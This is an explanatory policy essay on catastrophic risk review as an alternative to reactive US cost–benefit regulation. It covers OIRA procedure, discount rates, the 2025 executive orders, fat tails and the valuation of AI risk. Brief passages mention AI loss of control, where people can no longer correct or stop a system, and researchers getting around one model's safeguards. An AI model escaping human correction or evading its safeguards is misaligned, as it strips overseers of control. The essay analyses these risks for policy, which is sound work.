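# Catastrophic risk review for AI: an alternative to reactive cost–benefit regulation

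## What are cost–benefit regulation and catastrophic risk review?

A catastrophic risk review is a standing government process for identifying possible disasters before they happen, working out how each might come about, and recommending or ordering precautions. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore, 2022) proposed one for the United States that would cover dangers such as pandemics, asteroid strikes and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Livermore meant it to fill a gap in how federal agencies make rules.

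Cost–benefit regulation rests on cost–benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's expected gains and losses in money and compares the totals. An agency that wants to issue an important rule prepares such an analysis, and White House staff examine the rule and the analysis together before the agency may publish. This process, called regulatory review, starts only once an agency has a rule to propose. Livermore thinks the arrangement is imperfect but workable for car safety or air quality, where agencies have firm mandates and a long history of regulating. He worries about dangers on which no agency has proposed anything.

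### From proposal to court

President Clinton set the current procedure in Executive Order 12866, which he signed on 30 September 1993. It replaced two Reagan-era orders, and later presidents have amended it but kept it in force.

Suppose the Department of Transportation wants to require carmakers to fit a new safety part. It sends a list of its planned actions, including this rule, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA reviews only "significant" rules. Under Clinton's order, a rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or materially harm a sector, jobs, the environment or public health. A rule is also significant if it conflicts with another agency's work, changes the budget of a benefit or loan programme, or raises a novel legal or policy question.

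For a significant rule, the department must send OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the country needs it, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule meets the $100 million test, the department must also quantify those costs and benefits as far as it can and compare the rule with reasonable alternatives, including ones that involve no regulation.

OIRA then has 90 days to review the draft, which OMB's director can extend once by up to 30. Its staff may clear the draft, press for changes, or return it with written reasons. Unless a law or court order provides otherwise, the department cannot publish the proposal until OIRA has finished or the time has run out. A department head who disagrees with OIRA can take the dispute to the president. Once the proposal is public, anyone may comment on it, normally for at least 60 days. The department then revises the rule and sends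 the final version back to OIRA, which has 45 days to review it if the facts have not materially changed.

A carmaker that objects to the rule can sue, though not under Clinton's order, which gives nobody a right to enforce it. It would usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions. It would argue that the rule is "arbitrary or capricious", meaning roughly that the department did not reason from the evidence to the rule. As Livermore points out, the cost–benefit analysis is part of the record that the judges read, so an analysis written for the White House must also withstand review in court.

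President Trump changed this process in two ways in early 2025. Independent agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been exempt from OIRA review since 1993. His February order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), ended that exemption for everything except the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. A January order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. The Department of Transportation added the ten-for-one requirement to its own procedures in April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). A new rule to guard against a rare disaster would be subject to the same requirement as any other rule, unless a statute demanded it or it fell under one of the January order's exemptions,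 such as the one for national security.

### Putting a price on safety

The car part can illustrate the arithmetic, using invented figures. Carmakers sell 15 million cars in a year and the part adds $20 to each, so the total cost is $300 million. Engineers expect it to prevent 40 deaths over the life of those cars. To compare the cost with the deaths prevented, analysts need to put a dollar value on the reduction in risk.

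To put a dollar value on prevented deaths, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million for a change that should, on average, save one of them. The figure measures how people trade money against slight risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. At that value, the 40 prevented deaths are worth $400 million, and the rule's benefits exceed its costs by $100 million.

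The calculation must also account for timing, because carmakers pay for the part now, while the crashes it would make survivable are years away. Discounting converts future sums into present values. At an annual rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)^t today. A higher rate lowers that value, and the effect compounds each year, so discounting matters a great deal for disasters that may be a century away.

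Clinton's order directs agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires another, and to proceed only if the benefits "justify" the costs. The word "justify" allows agencies to consider benefits that nobody can express in money, and they often do. In the commentary *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025), a Harvard specialist who has worked on such analyses for decades, notes that the studies behind many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and that some do not quantify the benefits at all.

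Some statutes also keep agencies from basing decisions on a comparison of costs and benefits. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the Clean Air Act to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. The EPA still produced such valuations for the White House until January 2026, when it announced that it would stop while it looked for other techniques, saying the figures conveyed more certainty than they deserved. In November 2026, Leiserson and Bryant also called for tax and transfer rules to be exempt from the cost–benefit requirement in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

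### Circular A-4 and the discount rate

OMB's instructions for these calculations are in Circular A-4. OMB issued it in September 2003, revised it in November 2023, and went back to the 2003 text in early 2025.

The 2003 version has two discount rates, 3% and 7%, and agencies normally show their results at both. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from EDGI, an advocacy group that follows environmental data, explains that the 3% rate represents the consumption people give up and the 7% rate represents the investment they give up.

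The 2023 revision replaced them with a single rate of 2%. OMB (2023) averaged the yield on ten-year US government bonds over 30 years, after inflation, which gave 1.7%, then added 0.3 points to switch to a different measure of inflation. The rate stays at 2% until 2079 and then falls in steps to 1.1% for the years 2164 to 2172. It falls because future interest rates are uncertain. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates and averaged the discount factors, meaning the present value of one future dollar on each path. Paths with low rates contribute most to this average. If the rate over the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, a dollar in 100 years is worth either 37 cents or 5 cents today. The average is 21 cents, which corresponds to a steady rate of about 1.6%, lower than the 2% average of the two rates.

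For the car part, suppose that all the benefits arrive ten years after the sale. The choice of rate then settles whether the rule passes:

| Discount rate | Version of Circular A-4 | Present value of $400 million in ten years | Compared with the $300 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2003 | $203 million | Fails |
| 3% | 2003 | $298 million | Just fails |
| 2% | 2023 | $328 million | Passes |

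*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) describes two other changes in the revision that are relevant to catastrophes. OMB dropped the presumption of risk neutrality, under which a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. It also let agencies count effects on people outside the United States in some cases.

The revision was in effect too briefly to shape many rules. It applied to new proposals from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, Trump's deregulation order directed OMB's director to revoke it, with all its appendices, and to reinstate the text of 17 September 2003. (Robinson dates the rescission to January and Febrizio and colleagues date it to February, probably because one uses the date of the order and the other the date OMB acted on it.) The 3% and 7%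 rates therefore apply again, as does the presumption of risk neutrality. The 2023 version of Circular A-94, OMB's companion guidance on federal spending, had been revised along similar lines and was still in effect when Robinson wrote.

### What counts as a catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic risk. Congress defined the term "global catastrophic risk" in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which also ordered a federal assessment of such risks. The definition in the U.S. Code is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk is defined separately as the risk of outcomes that would end in human extinction, and neither definition specifies a number of deaths.

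Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. Covid-19 qualifies, based on the estimate he cites of 22 million deaths, but a nuclear power plant accident or a terrorist attack of the kind seen so far does not. He treats extinction and lesser catastrophes together because most policies that guard against one also guard against the other.

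The difference matters for disasters in the middle of the range. An attack that shut down a large country's electricity for a month and killed 200,000 people would fall far short of tens of millions of deaths, and it might not set back civilisation "at the global scale" either. But it would meet the same statute's looser definition of catastrophic "threats", which includes the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. It might also meet the national test in Livermore's draft presidential order, which covers risks that threaten "the continued viability of the national community". A review body that used the death count would leave the blackout to ordinary regulators, but it would have to examine the blackout under the looser statutory definition and might have to under Livermore's test.

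AI could cause harm of this size in several ways. In a cyberattack, a person using an AI model, or an AI system acting alone, breaks into the software that runs power grids, hospitals or banks. In biological misuse, a model gives someone the skill they would otherwise lack to make or spread a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whether or not anyone intended harm. The list of threats in the U.S. Code includes "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, which is broad enough to cover all of these, although it does not name AI. In September 2022, Phillips-Robins classed AI as a future risk, one that had not yet seriously threatened humanity's survival but could do so later.

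### Two senses of "alternative"

In a catastrophic risk review, reviewers start from a possible disaster and examine what anyone is doing about it. They can therefore assess a government's decision to do nothing, which rule-by-rule analysis can't do because it requires an agency to have drafted a rule.

People who call catastrophic risk review an alternative to cost–benefit regulation may want to replace only the reactive procedure and keep cost–benefit analysis as the test. Livermore, for example, would have OIRA search for neglected risks, then recommend the measures whose benefits justify their costs. Others may want to replace cost–benefit analysis itself because they think nobody can put a trustworthy probability on an unprecedented disaster. The usual substitute is some form of the precautionary principle, which calls for strong action against extreme threats even when their likelihood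 is unknown. Phillips-Robins considers and rejects this substitute, though he wants written reasoning alongside the numbers.

A government could make either change without the other. A review board could search for unexamined dangers but still judge every precaution by its net benefits, or an agency could adopt a precautionary test while reviewing only the rules that happen to be submitted to it.

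## Why does a reactive system leave catastrophic risks unexamined?

Livermore thinks that agencies could make a catastrophe more likely by acting badly, but that they are far more likely to do so by neglecting steps that would pass a cost–benefit test even under today's methods. These steps haven't been tested because nobody has proposed them.

### How a problem reaches an agency

An agency chooses which problems to work on, a step called agenda setting, before any formal procedure begins. It has limited staff, money and political goodwill, and many people compete for them. Congress writes its mandate, sets its budget and calls its officials to hearings. Presidents appoint loyalists to run it. Judges send rules back for more work, companies and campaigners lobby and sue, and a well-publicised accident can displace all its other priorities. In Livermore's account, none of these people has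 to ask which problem would yield the largest net benefit. A challenger also generally can't win in court by showing that the agency would have done more good by working on something else.

Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, reminded agencies in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* that they must still compare an intended rule with not regulating. But agencies have to make that comparison only for a rule that someone already wants. If no agency drafts a rule on AI models that could help a novice make a pathogen, no official has to explain in writing why doing nothing is the better choice.

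### Why inaction is legally safer

Issuing a rule takes work and exposes a department to legal risk. The department may spend years preparing a well-supported rule, and a hostile panel of appeal judges may still strike it down. It can avoid almost all of this work and risk by doing nothing. The Administrative Procedure Act does allow courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but plaintiffs must prove so much that Livermore calls the provision "nearly a dead letter".

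People can also petition an agency to make a rule and sue if it refuses, but judges defer heavily to refusals. The best-known exception is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The EPA had turned down a petition to regulate greenhouse gases, and the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act gave the agency authority to regulate them. Those petitioners had a broad statute and an agency in charge of it, but someone worried about losing control of an AI system has no equivalent statute or agency.

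Even that victory has proved fragile. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, which gave later climate rules their legal basis. According to The Straits Times' *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026), the Trump administration projects $1.5 trillion in savings from the deregulation it planned to complete by September 2026, mostly from repealing this finding.

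### Three causes of neglect

These legal incentives apply to every kind of risk. Livermore gives three further reasons why agencies neglect catastrophic ones in particular.

Legal responsibility is often unclear. Before Covid-19, public health officials knew a severe pandemic was possible, and earlier coronavirus outbreaks had given them warning. Yet authority was split between cities, states and the federal government, and among federal agencies that separately handled monitoring, vaccines and medical supplies. No agency had the job of preparing for the whole problem. Responsibility for AI was less clear still in 2022, when Livermore could not identify even a default agency whose job was to start thinking about the risk.

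Voters also bear little of the harm from a global disaster. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so most victims could not vote in a US election. Estimates of harm can depend heavily on how officials count foreign victims. In 2017 the EPA proposed to count only the damage that carbon emissions do inside the United States, which cut its estimate from about $40 a ton to between $1 and $6. People not yet born have no vote either, although a permanent setback to civilisation would harm them most.

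Livermore uses an asteroid to show why elections give presidents little reason to act on such risks. Suppose the chance of a strike is one in a million each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one strike in 50,000 years is then about 4.9% (1 − 0.999999^50,000), which he rounds to 5%. Over a four-year presidential term, the chance is about one in 250,000, and few presidents would spend political capital on a risk that small.

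By regulators' usual measures, the hazard is not negligible even in a single year. If an asteroid strike would kill all of the roughly 340 million Americans, a one-in-a-million chance of a strike each year amounts to 340 expected deaths a year. At the $10 million per statistical life used in the car example, removing the hazard would be worth $3.4 billion a year. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis could therefore support a large programme to find and deflect asteroids.

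The asteroid example fits AI less well. The odds of an asteroid strike barely change from one century to the next, while the danger from AI can change whenever a developer releases a new model. Livermore also assumed that most catastrophic risks were unlikely to occur within the next few decades. If an AI disaster could come within a few years, its victims would include today's voters, and short election cycles would explain much less of the neglect.

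His third cause is psychological. People struggle with very small probabilities and sometimes treat anything below a certain threshold as zero. They may also avoid thinking about a disaster because it frightens them, they feel helpless, or they dislike the remedy. For instance, many people may see government supervision of AI development as an intrusion on economic liberty, which gives them a motive to play down the danger.

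The psychological argument is the weakest of the three, as Livermore partly concedes. He cites research showing that people overestimate risks that are vivid or that they dread, and films have made some catastrophes very vivid. He calls the overall effect ambiguous, so psychology alone can't establish that governments give too little attention to catastrophes in general. It may better explain why they focus on the wrong ones, or focus on catastrophes only after an alarming event. Either error would matter in a system that doesn't require anyone to compare possible disasters.

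### Do agencies already regulate too much?

The main rival view is that agencies overregulate. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek larger budgets and wider mandates because these bring pay and prestige. Public choice theorists, who apply economic reasoning to politics, add that established companies may welcome regulation that their smaller competitors can't afford to comply with. Staff who believe in their agency's mission may also pursue it and neglect everything else.

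If this view is right, a reactive system should work well. Agencies would propose every rule they could, including rules against catastrophes, and OIRA would only have to reject those whose costs exceeded their benefits.

Livermore finds some truth in each of these claims but doubts that they establish a general tendency. An agency head, unlike a company executive, earns no bonus for growth, and a bigger mandate brings more hostile hearings and lawsuits. Some political appointees have seemed to want their agencies to shrink. Companies may lobby for rules that hurt their rivals, but they also lobby to escape rules altogether and leave the public to bear the cost.

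These replies show that overregulation isn't inevitable, though Livermore doesn't measure how common it is. He accepts that agencies may be too active in areas a president has made a priority, and says only evidence about a particular area can show whether they are. Niskanen's theory also doesn't easily explain why a risk would go unclaimed by any agency, since an ambitious official should want to claim it.

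A recent case in AI policy gives Livermore some support, because political pressure narrowed the government's role before any cost–benefit review could have done so. The White House withdrew a draft order on frontier models in May 2026 after the president reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The draft would reportedly have asked developers to share certain models with the government up to 90 days in advance. A weaker order followed in June.

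### What the 2025 orders mean for an AI safety rule

Suppose the Commerce Department wants to require developers to test each new frontier model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, and expects the tests to cost them $150 million in total. Three White House documents from 2025 would make that rule harder to issue or easier to remove.

Executive Order 14192, the ten-for-one order, would affect the rule before the department proposed it. Unless the law requires otherwise, an agency needs the approval of OMB's director to add a rule to the government's published regulatory agenda. It also needs the director's written approval to issue a rule that is missing from the latest agenda. When Livermore wrote in 2022, OIRA had very little influence over what agencies chose to work on. OMB, OIRA's parent office, can now keep rules off the agenda and require additions to it. A catastrophic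 risk review would need much the same power, but the order's stated purpose is to reduce the cost of regulation.

The department would then have to find ten deregulatory actions with combined savings of at least $150 million. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, told agencies to count only costs in this calculation, at a 7% discount rate. Any deaths the tests might prevent would therefore count only in the ordinary cost–benefit analysis, which the department must also complete, and even enormous benefits would not remove the need for offsets. Commerce could use repeals from anywhere in the department, but a small agency with few rules to repeal might have to ask OMB's director for credits from another agency. Since fiscal year 2026, agencies have also faced an annual cap on the total cost of their new rules.

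The order's national security exemption is narrower than it looks. Under Clark's guidance, the cost–benefit analysis must show that security is the rule's main direct benefit. OIRA must also agree that the agency has "good cause" to skip the usual public comment period, an exception meant largely for urgent or unusual cases. A rule that Commerce had prepared carefully over two years would hardly qualify. An emergency rule may get relief, but usually this only gives the agency more time to find ten rules to repeal. The exemptions therefore favour waiting for a crisis over preparing for one.

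It is uncertain how much the offsets will deter agencies. Trump's first-term version required agencies to repeal two rules for each new one, and Notice & Comment's *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025) describes that version as "more smoke than fire". The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that three of the five agencies it examined had not needed to postpone planned rules. But the Coast Guard had set aside 13 projects, including some on commercial fishing vessels.

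Executive Order 14215 brought independent agencies under OIRA review, so it would matter more if the rule came from an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. The order also makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees. The commission therefore could not interpret an old consumer protection statute as covering frontier models if the White House disagreed.

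Clark's guidance on this second order makes review of such a rule almost certain. He told agencies that OIRA would consider the "major questions" doctrine when deciding whether a rule is significant. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president may remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The White House's July regulatory agenda was the first to include those agencies' plans, as National Law Review's *Trump Administration Aims to Eliminate a Record Number of Regulations* (2026) reported.

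OMB's October 2025 memorandum, M-25-36, could speed up the testing rule's repeal but not its adoption. OIRA now aims to review most repeals within 28 days, and repeals of "facially unlawful" rules within 14, compared with 90 days for a new rule. The memorandum also tells agencies to repeal facially unlawful rules without public comment, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). On Notice & Comment's reading, agencies may decide whether those repeals need a cost–benefit analysis. A rule that took years to adopt might be repealed within weeks, although courts could reject this broad use of "good cause" to skip public comment.

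Livermore described a system biased towards the status quo. These documents bias it towards fewer rules, because they make repeal easier and new protection harder. OMB's *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025) required agencies to send OIRA a one-page explanation when they had identified a rule as possibly unlawful but had not targeted it for repeal. OIRA can evidently demand reasons for inaction, but this requirement did not cover dangers that agencies had left unregulated.

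### Would cost–benefit review stop a frontier AI rule?

OIRA review probably would not block strict rules, judging by how it worked up to mid-2024. Agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during review, and OIRA formally returned fewer than 1%. An administration that wanted a strict rule could usually overrule its own reviewers. Many analyses were also too thin to show that a rule should be weaker. Cecot and Hahn (2020) found that only 37 of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 put figures on at least some costs and some benefits.

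Courts were fairly tolerant too. Agencies lost about 30% of challenges to their rules, but few of those cases were decided on the substance of a cost–benefit analysis. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a rule meant to help prevent financial crises, although the agency had not quantified that benefit. The court wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". An agency could use similar reasoning to defend a rule meant to prevent an unprecedented AI disaster.

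This record supports Livermore's view that the main obstacle comes before the cost–benefit analysis. It offers less reassurance about rules proposed now, because it predates the ten-for-one order and largely predates the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Limits on agencies' legal authority may be a greater obstacle than the analysis itself. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

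### Does the diagnosis still fit AI?

In June 2026 the US government acted on frontier models without making a rule. An executive order set up voluntary sharing of new models with the government before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the executive order relies on broad presidential discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the combination as licensing in all but name. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the framework for sharing models was still unpublished in October.

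The government now acts on AI, and the problem is more than the lack of a responsible agency. By June the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while Commerce had an agreement to test the company's models before release. Livermore's account of rulemaking may help explain why officials turned to other tools. If a formal rule requires ten repeals, a long review and a defence in court, officials have reason to prefer an order that avoids all three.

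His complaint about reactive government still applies. Commerce acted after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of the models, Fable 5. It reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply and published no criteria for its decision, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, officials overreacted to a vivid danger. A review could have compared the models before officials had to decide whether to shut one down.

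## How should a small chance of an enormous loss be weighed?

A board that searched for neglected dangers would find more possible precautions than a government could afford, so it would need a way to choose among them. Livermore would use cost–benefit analysis, which works well enough for car parts but can produce strange results when a loss is very distant, very large or very unlikely.

### Losses decades away

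A disaster 50 years from now that would cost $1 trillion has a present value of about $34 billion at a 7% discount rate, $228 billion at 3% and $372 billion at 2%. A $100 billion measure certain to prevent it would fail a cost–benefit test at 7% and pass easily at the two lower rates. The same arithmetic applies to deaths. At 7%, 29 deaths 50 years from now count for about as much as one death today, while at 2% it takes fewer than three.

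Discounting matters much less if an AI catastrophe could come soon. If the $1 trillion loss came five years from now, it would be worth $713 billion today at a 7% discount rate and $906 billion at 2%. Someone who expects the danger within a decade can accept the government's highest rate and still reach much the same answer. For near-term AI risks, the harder disputes are about the probability and size of the harm.

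### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

People's heights follow a bell curve, so nobody is twice as tall as average. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes are much more common than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins gives the example of American share prices, whose largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been about 16%. Deaths from pandemics and wars are fat-tailed too, and the worst few events account for most of the total.

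Analysts often don't know whether the possible harms from a new danger follow a bell curve or a distribution with a fat tail. Climate scientists, for example, have estimated a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. Under a bell curve, warming would have little chance of going much beyond six degrees, but with a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1%. The result of a cost–benefit analysis would then depend mostly on that 1%.

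The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that fat tails could make cost–benefit analysis unusable. His "dismal theorem" assumes a sufficiently fat tail and a form of risk aversion in which each further fall in consumption hurts more than the last, with the harm growing without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman expected such tails where data are scarce, because analysts who are unsure how widely outcomes vary must assign higher probabilities to extreme ones. Under these assumptions the expected loss is infinite, which implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce the danger.

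A simplified example shows how this happens. Let welfare equal −1/C, where C is consumption as a share of today's level. Welfare is −1 now, −10 if consumption falls to a tenth, and −100 if it falls to a hundredth. Suppose the chance of a fall to a tenth is 1 in 100, the chance of a fall to a hundredth is 1 in 1,000, and each further tenfold fall is again a tenth as likely. Each step's probability times its welfare is −0.1, so the total falls by another 0.1 with every step the analyst adds. If each step were instead a hundredth as likely as the one before, the additions would shrink and the total would settle at about −0.11.

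William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Many fat tails are not fat enough to produce an infinite loss. The assumption about welfare also implies that people would pay any sum to avoid even the slightest chance of extinction, but people don't behave that way.

Phillips-Robins agrees that the loss can't be infinite, since extinction limits how bad things can get. But analysts must then decide how bad extinction is, and their choice can determine the answer. In the example above, stopping the calculation at a thousandth of today's consumption gives a total of −0.3, and stopping it at a millionth gives −0.6. He concludes that officials should use such results as a guide to the direction of policy and not take the exact figures literally. That advice seems to apply at least as well to AI,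 where analysts have less data to fit a curve to than climate scientists do.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

A large enough finite loss can also cause problems. Suppose an official can fund either an air pollution programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand lives, or research with a tiny chance of preventing human extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the research is ranked higher however small the chance. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

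Estimates of the cost of extinction vary widely. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested a minimum of $600 trillion, partly because he thought people might demand little or no compensation for bearing a minuscule risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about a lawsuit to stop a physics experiment that might destroy the Earth, rejects that adjustment because a life is worth the same whatever the odds of losing it. It values 6 billion people at $5 million each, for a loss of $30 quadrillion, fifty times Posner's figure. It then adds future life at $129,000 per person per year, or $774 trillion for each year that humanity would have survived.

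With these figures, avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be worth $30 million if only the people alive today counted. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years, and nobody discounted those years, it would be worth about $774 billion. Anyone who could describe an extinction scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening could then block almost any experiment.

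The simplest answer is to treat very small probabilities as zero. According to Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has let agencies do this for some small and uncertain risks of disaster. But a cutoff at one in 100,000 a year would exclude Livermore's asteroid, which ordinary analysis does not treat as negligible. A cutoff also leads to inconsistent choices. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success to save vastly more lives. If they keep accepting such trades, they eventually reach a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and they can't easily say which trade was wrong.

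Phillips-Robins prefers to doubt the estimate. A claim that a project will save ten lives may be believable, but a claim of billions suggests an error in the analysis. Suppose that most projects have effects of around 1 unit, good or bad, and that a claimed benefit of X units has a margin of error of X units. Under the standard formula for combining an estimate with prior experience, the best guess of the true benefit is X/(1 + X²). That gives 0.5 for a claim of 1 unit, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. In this example, increasing the claim above 1 unit lowers the best guess. Such cases are one reason he wants written reasoning alongside the numbers.

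This reply works for far-fetched claims, but it could also lead officials to dismiss real dangers merely because they are unprecedented. Fanaticism is less of a worry for AI risk as a whole, since many published estimates are several per cent. It is more of a worry for individual measures. For example, a single research grant might lower the risk by one part in a billion, and nobody could check whether it had.

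### Does standard analysis already justify spending more?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes. They use the cost–benefit methods that US agencies already use, and their case doesn't depend on giving any weight to future generations.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They base its likelihood mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

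Shulman and Thornley next put together a package of precautions, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They chose most of their other inputs to make the package look worse:

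| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| US population | 330 million |
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Present value, discounted for ten years at 7% | $646 billion |
| Cost, all paid at the start | $400 billion |

The $7 million is the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and the department's main figure was $11.8 million. With that figure, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think is more realistic, the benefits exceed $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

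The result depends on the 0.1-point cut in risk. Ord's estimates do not enter the table, but on his numbers the cut would be about a twentieth of the decade's risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the cut by imagining a huge set of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. They call this a low bar but acknowledge that they have not fully defended it. With the table's inputs, the package is worthwhile only if the cut is at least about 0.06 points, or 1 in 1,600, so modest doubt about the precautions would be enough to reverse the result. With the department's main value of a life and a 3% rate, the threshold would be about 1 in 4,000.

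Pandemic measures make up about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and AI safety and governance at most $10 billion. The pandemic part also has independent support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures' yearly cost. Analysts can use history to estimate how often pandemics like Covid occur. They have no similar record for AI disasters, so the AI part of the package depends much more on judgement.

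In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) looks at AI alone. He calculates that, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during Covid-19 to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Most versions of his formal model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, again with no value placed on future generations.

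One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's package includes about $1 billion a year for AI. The two results are compatible because Shulman and Thornley listed things a government could buy now, whereas Jones estimated how much would be worth paying if the money reduced the risk. Neither calculation shows that AI safety work could make good use of $300 billion a year.

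Jones told his own business school, Stanford GSB (2026), that even a 1% probability justifies economically large action. He has since gone on leave to work at Anthropic, but Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* notes that he wrote his papers on the subject before the move.

Jones's $100,000 figure also applies the value of a statistical life outside its usual range. Analysts usually derive that value from changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, and Jones applies it to a risk 100 times as large. Nobody can pay more than they have, so the amount people would pay per unit of risk must eventually fall as the risk grows. Shulman and Thornley's cut in risk of 0.055 percentage points, or 5.5 in 10,000, is much closer to the usual range.

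*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even higher figure. In its model, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to remove the risk, even if that risk is set at 1% to represent the very low estimates of the AI scientist Yann LeCun. The baseline assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year and sets risk aversion at 1.5. At any level of risk aversion above 1, the planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction. In the formula economists normally use, a level above 1 means that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, which is the assumption behind the dismal theorem. Anyone persuaded by Nordhaus's reply to Weitzman therefore has reason to distrust this estimate too.

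### Can anyone put a number on it?

All these calculations need a probability, or at least a change in one. John Maynard Keynes thought that for some questions no such number exists. In 1937 he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability about, for example, a European war or the price of copper 20 years ahead. Decision theorists now call this deep uncertainty. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply the idea to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and subjection to robots, and think people can only tell stories about them.

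Phillips-Robins considers deep uncertainty incoherent as a guide to policy. He draws on Milton Friedman's argument that people behave as if they assigned probabilities, whatever they say. Someone who says nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway, but still takes the train, must think the chance is very small. Officials are in the same position, because doing nothing about a danger is also a choice.

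He also describes an argument from betting. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a treaty passes, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. They have spent $1.20 and will certainly get back $1. People can rule out such losses only if their bets follow the rules of probability, which seems to require assigning probabilities to the outcomes.

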